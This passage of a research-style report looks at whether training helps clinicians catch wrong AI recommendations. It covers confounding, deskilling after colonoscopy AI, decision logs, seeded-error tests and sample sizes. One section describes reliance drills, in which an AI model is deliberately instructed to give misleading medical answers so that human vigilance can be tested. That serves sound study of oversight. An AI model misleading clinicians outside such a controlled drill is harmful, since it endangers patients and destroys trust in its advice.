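In the wound study, nurses with a certificate caught about 12 percentage points more errors than those without, after adjustment. A course that teaches people to recognise damaged skin very likely does help them notice when software has misjudged it. But a gap of this size could also appear if the course taught nothing and better clinicians simply chose to take it.

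Statistical adjustment can remove some of this difference if the researchers have measured what makes the groups differ. Kücking and colleagues did not measure carefulness, and they measured unaided skill with only six images. Such a short test will misjudge many people, so some of the difference in skill between the groups will remain after adjustment and look like an effect of the certificate.

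In the same analysis, women followed wrong recommendations about 8 points less often than men, a difference nearly two-thirds as large as the one associated with the certificate. The gender difference doesn't show that a hospital could improve detection by changing its clinicians' gender. The certificate difference comes from the same equation, so it doesn't show that certifying more clinicians would improve detection either.

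People who take part in these studies may also differ from those who don't. The wound researchers emailed 1,893 German hospitals, and 333 people took part, of whom 210 gave complete answers. Rainey and colleagues recruited at a radiology congress and through social media. If certified specialists who are confident in their skills volunteer and less confident ones don't, the certificate will look like a better predictor than it is.

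A hospital can use a predictor to choose who should work unsupervised next week, even if nobody knows why the predictor works. But to decide whether to pay for a course, it needs to know what the course would change, and that takes the kind of randomised trial that AI-literacy courses still lack. Seniority, wound certificates and completed medical training all indicate knowledge of the medical task, so a course on an AI tool should perhaps cover the relevant medicine as well as how AI works.

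### Does a qualification stay valid?

A certificate shows what a clinician could do on the day of the assessment. If relying on AI weakens those skills, a senior clinician with strong credentials could become worse at catching errors while the credentials stay the same. AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* cites research suggesting that overuse of AI can harm critical thinking, clinical skills and creativity. Direct evidence on clinical skills is limited; Sánchez's search found only one study of whether clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

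Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

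Before they began using AI, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided procedures (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, so about 39 patients may have gone home with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

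That reading assumes the patients were alike. Nobody randomly assigned the endoscopists to use AI, and Sánchez notes that seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences. A group of similar endoscopists who never used the software would have shown whether detection fell over those months anyway. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could lose the habit of searching hard more quickly than the ability to recognise what they see.

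Routine use could instead improve endoscopists' skill if the software's marks teach them which growths they tend to overlook. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that there is little evidence on whether endoscopists gain or lose skill over time.

The Polish study also measured unaided work, not oversight of AI. The two are connected through omission errors, because when the software misses a growth, the endoscopist has to spot it unaided. If unaided detection really fell by a fifth, the doctors would probably also catch fewer of the growths the software misses, but the study did not measure this.

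A hospital could watch for such a decline using figures it may already collect. Norway's national endoscopy registry, for example, tracks the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 mm. But assessing one doctor would require many cases. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 34 unaided procedures each in the later period. With so few, a doctor whose true detection rate was still 28% could easily record anything from 13% to 44%, so the hospital couldn't tell a real loss of skill from bad luck.

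Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reported on 29 October that US hospitals were putting safeguards in place to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Almost two months earlier, Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, described how Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Banner's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Vetting can keep poor tools away from trainees, but to find out whether an experienced doctor's skills have slipped, a hospital also has to review work the doctor has done without AI.

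Hospital leaders disagree about how much unaided skill clinicians will need. In a *Newsweek* conference discussion reported in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI isn't there, and that part of his job is working out which skills clinicians need to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, was more relaxed. He once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic techniques wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons can handle many of those complications with the newer techniques.

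Chehade's example shows that medicine can sometimes let an old skill go once something else does the same job safely. It applies less well to AI oversight, because a hospital that relies on endoscopists to find the growths the software misses needs them to be able to find growths unaided. The hospital can let that skill fade only when it has another way to catch what the software misses.

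## How can a hospital test whether recorded training improves oversight?

To find out whether a course helped, a hospital has to link its training records, which show who took which course and when, to how the same people handle right and wrong AI recommendations. Five searches on 4 December 2026 of open-access articles in PubMed, the preprint server arXiv, the general web and the news found no study that links training records to the detection of wrong AI recommendations in practice. The searches were limited, and a hospital may have done this work without publishing it.

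Many cancer services would have had little recorded training to link to oversight. *Implementation of AI in oncology*, a systematic review, found that most projects gave users little or no formal training. One project gave trainee surgeons a one-minute video before they used the system.

Two studies of tools in daily use collected part of the data needed for such a test. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) analysed which answers from a clinical LLM its users accepted or rejected. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians may have been more careful or harder to please, or they may have asked harder questions, and rejection rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

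*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians using AI Consult, which reviews a visit as it happens and marks serious concerns in red. The researchers had the tool's first and last ratings for each visit. Among the clinicians who responded best (the 10th percentile), the share of visits left in red fell from 20% at the start to zero at the end. Those at the 90th percentile slipped back, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention. The ratings broadly matched clinicians' own grading of severity, but they came from the AI, so a clinician who rightly ignored a mistaken red mark would be counted as failing.

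### A log with four fields

*Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes the overruling log, a simple record of every time an expert in an imaging department adjusts or discards the AI's result. It suggests using these logs to spot differences between diagnosticians and possible training needs. The logs are a reasonable start, but measuring oversight requires four pieces of information about each decision: the clinician's first judgement, the AI's output, the final decision, and the truth as later tests or reviewers establish it.

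| First judgement | AI output | Final decision | Truth | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer | Cancer | Cancer | Cancer | The clinician accepted a useful correction |
| No cancer | Cancer | No cancer | Cancer | The clinician rejected right advice |
| Cancer | No cancer | Cancer | Cancer | The clinician rejected wrong advice |
| Cancer | No cancer | No cancer | Cancer | The clinician gave up a right answer for a wrong one |
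| No cancer | No cancer | No cancer | Cancer | Both missed it, and the AI may have changed nothing |

The last two rows look identical without the first column. A hospital that blamed every shared error on automation bias would exaggerate the problem, because doctors and AI sometimes reach the same wrong diagnosis independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When doctors couldn't see the AI's wrong answer, they still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

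The software can capture a clinician's first judgement by hiding its output until the clinician has entered an answer. This takes time, and committing to an answer may change how clinicians respond to the advice. A hospital could limit both effects by doing this for a random sample of cases.

The correct answer for each case is usually harder to get. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* compared auditors' ratings of mental health services before and after the auditors received AI support. With AI support, they passed fewer records on one item, evidence-based treatment, but no independent reviewer had judged the disputed records, so the auditors might have become more accurate or might have absorbed the AI's bias. The paper recommends a randomised crossover, in which people work with and without AI in random order, and the software delays or hides its output.

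To test how well clinicians detect AI errors, a hospital needs someone other than those clinicians to identify the errors. Under the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician lists the errors in each AI-written discharge document under seven headings, including omissions and hallucinations. This is a good way to learn how the tool fails, but the list leaves out any errors the physician missed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study at 16 Kenyan clinics, used an independent panel of experienced local physicians. The panelists trained together, and several judged each aspect of a case.

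Even independent verification can distort the result if it covers only some patients. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, list this problem, called partial verification, among the weaknesses of thyroid research. Suppose software wrongly rates 20 cancerous thyroid nodules as harmless. Doctors distrust 10 of the ratings and order biopsies, which reveal the cancer. If only 5 of the other 10 cancers are found during the study, the log will show that doctors caught 10 of 15 known errors, or 67%, when they actually caught 10 of 20, or 50%. To limit this bias, the hospital has to follow up a sample of the patients for whom the doctor and the software agreed.

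Once the log exists, linking it to training records is fairly easy. The hospital adds the staff number, date and software version to each row, then checks whether the clinician had completed the relevant course by that date. Decisions made before the clinician completed the course count as untrained, even if the clinician has a certificate now.

### What 499 disagreements reveal

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, collected all four fields in a reader study at a hospital in Seoul. Three professors and ten residents classified 100 endoscope images of the ear as showing one of two middle ear diseases or neither. Three months later they read the images again in a different order, with the AI's answer. Two specialists had already agreed on the correct diagnosis for each image.

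The 13 readers made 1,300 assessments, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They resolved 79.2% of these disagreements in the AI's favour.

| Readers | Disagreements | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct after accepting | Correct after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 66% | 48 of 50 | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 152 of 157 | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 179 of 188 | 8 of 48 |
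| All | 499 | 79% | 379 of 395 (95.9%) | 33 of 104 (31.7%) |

The detection and false rejection rates give a fairer picture than the last column, which doesn't show that clinicians should reject less. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, so most disagreements were with correct advice, and even a careful reader's rejections would include many mistakes.

Yi and colleagues don't report those rates, but their counts allow an estimate. The AI was wrong on 5 images, so the 13 readers made 65 assessments with wrong advice and 1,235 with right advice. They reached the correct diagnosis despite wrong advice at least 33 times, the number of correct rejections in the table. They may have done so up to five more times, by correcting a mistake they had first shared with the AI. This gives a detection rate of at least 51%.

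Of the 1,171 correct final diagnoses, readers reached 33 to 38 despite wrong advice, so the other 1,135 or so agreed with right advice. Readers rejected right advice about 100 times in 1,235, a false rejection rate of roughly 8%. They could distinguish wrong advice from right much better than chance, even though two-thirds of their rejections after a disagreement ended in a wrong diagnosis.

About a third of the false rejections probably had little to do with the AI. In 33 assessments, a reader's first diagnosis was correct and matched the AI's, yet the reader chose a different one three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation between readings. A log that recorded the first judgement minutes before the final one would contain less of this variation.

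The study did not compare trained readers with untrained ones, and it did not take place in routine care. Readers saw single still images and typically spent three seconds on each. The set included no images of completely normal ears and excluded images on which the two specialists had disagreed. Everyone read without AI first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of AI for eye disease, found a similar difference by experience. When their preliminary decisions disagreed with the AI's top prediction, trainees changed 75.4% of them, compared with 42.6% for experts. When participants kept their first answer, 19.5% of cases were errors that the AI could have helped them correct, and only 3.5% were cases where they rightly resisted wrong advice. Training these doctors only to be sceptical might have made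 their decisions worse.

### Good tools leave few errors to study

A hospital has to wait longer for mistakes to study when its software is more accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung pathology cases with and without AI. AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 (2.3%) of the 5,264 AI-assisted observations.

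The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120, a detection rate near 22%, and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93. But in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, and only 12 had changed from right to wrong. At most 39 of the 120 unassisted diagnoses can have been right, so at least 12 of 39, or about three in ten, changed from right to wrong when the pathologists saw the wrong prediction.

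Divided among eight pathologists, 120 errors is 15 each. A pathologist whose true detection rate was 22% could easily catch anywhere from zero to six of 15 by chance, so the trial's results can't show who needs training. At the same error rate, a pathologist would have to read about 440 cases to encounter ten errors, and someone would have to confirm the diagnosis in all 440.

A hospital cannot use incident reports alone to calculate how often clinicians catch AI errors, because it would also need to count the errors that nobody noticed. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, describe how Duke Health adds an AI flag to its ordinary patient safety reports so that AI specialists join the review. This should help the hospital learn from events that staff report, but Joyce and colleagues warn that staff may fail to report AI-related events or attribute them to something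 else.

### Planting errors without harming patients

Hospitals can get more errors to test with by deliberately adding them to the recommendations clinicians review. This is safest with old cases that have confirmed diagnoses, away from patient care. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues point out that LLMs can also generate realistic written cases, which makes large tests affordable. As in a practice set, correct recommendations should greatly outnumber errors, and the errors should resemble the tool's real failures.

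Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a test closer to daily work. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes an AI tool's output worse to see whether users follow its advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. Staff can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In one example, GPT-4o Mini, instructed to mislead, attributed a heart sound to a narrowed valve instead of a hole between two chambers of the heart.

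Their medical example is software that drafts replies to patients' emails. About once in every thousand emails, the model adds a small but important medical error. If the doctor tries to send the email, the system stops it and tells the doctor about the mistake. Hunter and colleagues compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since a planted medical error concerns a real patient. A hospital would need several safeguards:

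- The system must be able to block the action before it reaches the patient, as the email system does.
- Drills should use non-urgent tasks, and clinicians should be able to suspend them when an emergency arises.
- Someone other than the participant must know which output is false, restore the right version promptly and make sure the false text doesn't stay in the patient's record.
- Investigators should check afterwards for harm, including delays, and debrief the clinician.
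- If nobody could reliably stop the error in time, the drill belongs in a simulator.

The last rule excludes live drills that hide a sepsis alert or remove the mark from a real cancer. A radiology department could instead mix old mammograms into the day's reading list, so that no current patient's care depends on how they are read.

If only one email in a thousand is a drill, drills are too rare to measure a person's detection rate. A doctor who sends 20 emails a day would get one drill every 50 working days, and ten drills would take about two years. A single failure is very weak evidence about a doctor's detection rate, since a doctor who catches 70% of errors will still fail three drills in ten on average. Drills also test only whether a doctor catches errors, so the hospital should log how often the same doctor rejects correct drafts.

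A drill may also work as training. Hunter and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted errors and immediate feedback on them. If the students who had this drill then followed bad advice less often than those who had only the AI, the drill would have taught them something. The trial would also compare overall scores, to check whether the drill had made students too suspicious of the AI.

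### Comparing trained with untrained staff

The simplest design is to give the same seeded-error test to staff who have and haven't taken the course. It needs only the training records and a set of test cases. But careful clinicians may volunteer for courses, which makes the training look better than it is, or managers may send the people who make the most mistakes, which makes it look worse. Also testing everyone before the course reduces this bias, because it lets the hospital compare improvements instead of final scores. Some bias remains if the people who chose the course would have improved faster anyway.

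In a staggered rollout, every ward eventually gets the training, but chance decides the order:

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Ward B | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
| Ward C | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

Many hospitals can't train everyone at once, so staggering the training may cost them little extra. A comparison of trained and untrained months has to account for other changes over time, because the trained months come later. In the meantime, the vendor may have updated the software, or staff may have learned from using it. The clinicians in the AI Consult study came to avoid common mistakes before the tool alerted them. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that improvement would have looked like the effect of any course they took during the study.

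Comparing wards within the same month removes the effect of changes that affect every ward equally. It doesn't correct for nurses who move between wards and take what they learned with them, and staff on untrained wards may also learn from repeated tests. With only three wards, the ward that trains first could also have the most experienced staff by chance.

A hospital can run a two-by-two trial that randomly assigns clinicians to take the course or wait for it, and randomly varies whether the AI's advice on each case is right or wrong.

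| | Rejected right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet trained | 8% | 40% |
| Trained | 11% | 55% |

The hospital needs both columns. In this example, the course raises the detection rate by 15 points and the false rejection rate by 3. The second Pakistani trial tested only trained physicians, so its results fill only the bottom row. Ideally, some clinicians see each case with right advice and others see it with wrong advice, so that the hard cases don't all fall in one column.

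Random assignment removes self-selection if the hospital compares everyone it assigned to the course with everyone it told to wait. Excluding people who never attended would reintroduce it. The hospital can use training records to estimate the effect on those who did attend. Suppose the offer of a course raises the average detection rate by 12 percentage points, and the records show that 80% of those offered it attended and nobody in the other group did. If the offer alone changes nothing, the average effect on those who attended is 12 ÷ 0.8, or 15 points.

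The test can still bias the results. Clinicians who have just taken a course about AI errors may guess that the test contains errors, and they may forget the lesson by the following month. A hospital can give the waiting group an unrelated course of the same length, tell both groups the same things about the test, and repeat the test six months later. It would still need some evidence from ordinary work, because the test only measures behaviour under test conditions.

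### How many clinicians would it take?

Suppose untrained clinicians catch 40% of seeded errors and the hospital hopes that training will raise this to 55%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the course does nothing. If every decision were independent, the number of errors needed in each group would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170.

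Decisions by the same clinician are not independent, because a careful clinician tends to catch more errors than a hurried one. If each clinician judges *m* errors and the correlation between one person's results is *r*, the hospital must multiply the required number of errors by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The hospital then needs about 323 errors per group, which requires 33 clinicians in each group.

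| Seeded errors per clinician | Clinicians per group | Total errors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 240 |
| 10 | 33 | 330 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 |
| 50 | 21 | 1,050 |

Giving each clinician more errors to judge reduces the number of clinicians needed, but each added error helps less. The hospital would need at least 17 clinicians per group however many errors each one judged, so a department with 20 radiologists can't run this trial alone. Several hospitals could run it together if they used the same software. If the course raised detection by only 7.5 points, they would need about 130 clinicians per group, each judging ten errors.

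Relying on natural errors would be far slower. At the error rate in the lung pathology trial, getting 330 errors would take about 14,500 cases per group.

The trial could miss a harmful rise in false rejections. If the 10 errors sit among 90 correct recommendations, each group makes nearly 3,000 decisions about correct advice, but with the same correlation these carry only as much information as about 300 independent decisions. If untrained clinicians reject 10% of correct advice, the trial could reliably detect a rise of about 8 points. But with one recommendation in ten wrong, a rise of 1.7 points would cancel a 15-point gain in detection if both kinds of mistake did equal harm. A trial of this size could therefore show that training was worthwhile only if the mistakes training prevented were much more serious than those it caused.

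### Surveillance, altered behaviour and punishment

A log that records each doctor's first guess and final answer by name can also be used for surveillance. Clinicians may reasonably fear that managers will use it to rank them, or that a lawyer will ask for it after a patient is harmed. The hospital needs only group results to test whether training improves oversight, so a research team could replace names with codes and give managers the averages. Codes protect people less well in a small department, such as one with five people. The hospital should also agree with staff beforehand who can see individual results and when it will delete them.

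Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could make staff anxious, since anyone might be tricked at any moment. Some might avoid the drills by using AI tools that the hospital doesn't monitor. The hospital should tell staff that drills take place, but not when, and check whether morale suffers.

People who know that errors are coming will probably check more carefully, so a test may overstate how well they check when they don't expect errors. According to the Kenyan study, this effect was minimal because the AI was evaluated within the clinics' live record system. Live drills have the same advantage, but the bad advice in them can also make people distrust good advice. Clinicians in Kenya reported losing confidence in the tool when it gave responses that didn't fit, and they ignored many useful recommendations. If drills had a similar effect, they would damage the oversight the hospital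 is trying to measure. The hospital could watch for this by tracking how often clinicians reject correct recommendations after a drill.

Individual scores are also a poor basis for punishment. If each clinician were tested on ten seeded errors, an average untrained clinician from the sample-size example would match or beat an average trained one about a third of the time. Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a warning, then a course for people who keep accepting errors, and changes to the workplace if the problem is widespread. Joyce and colleagues recommend tracking how staff use AI tools, retraining them as needed and removing access for serious misuse. Missing a seeded error in a test is not serious misuse. If clinicians lose pay or access for accepting wrong advice but face no penalty for rejecting right advice, their safest course is to reject more advice, right or wrong, which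 harms patients.
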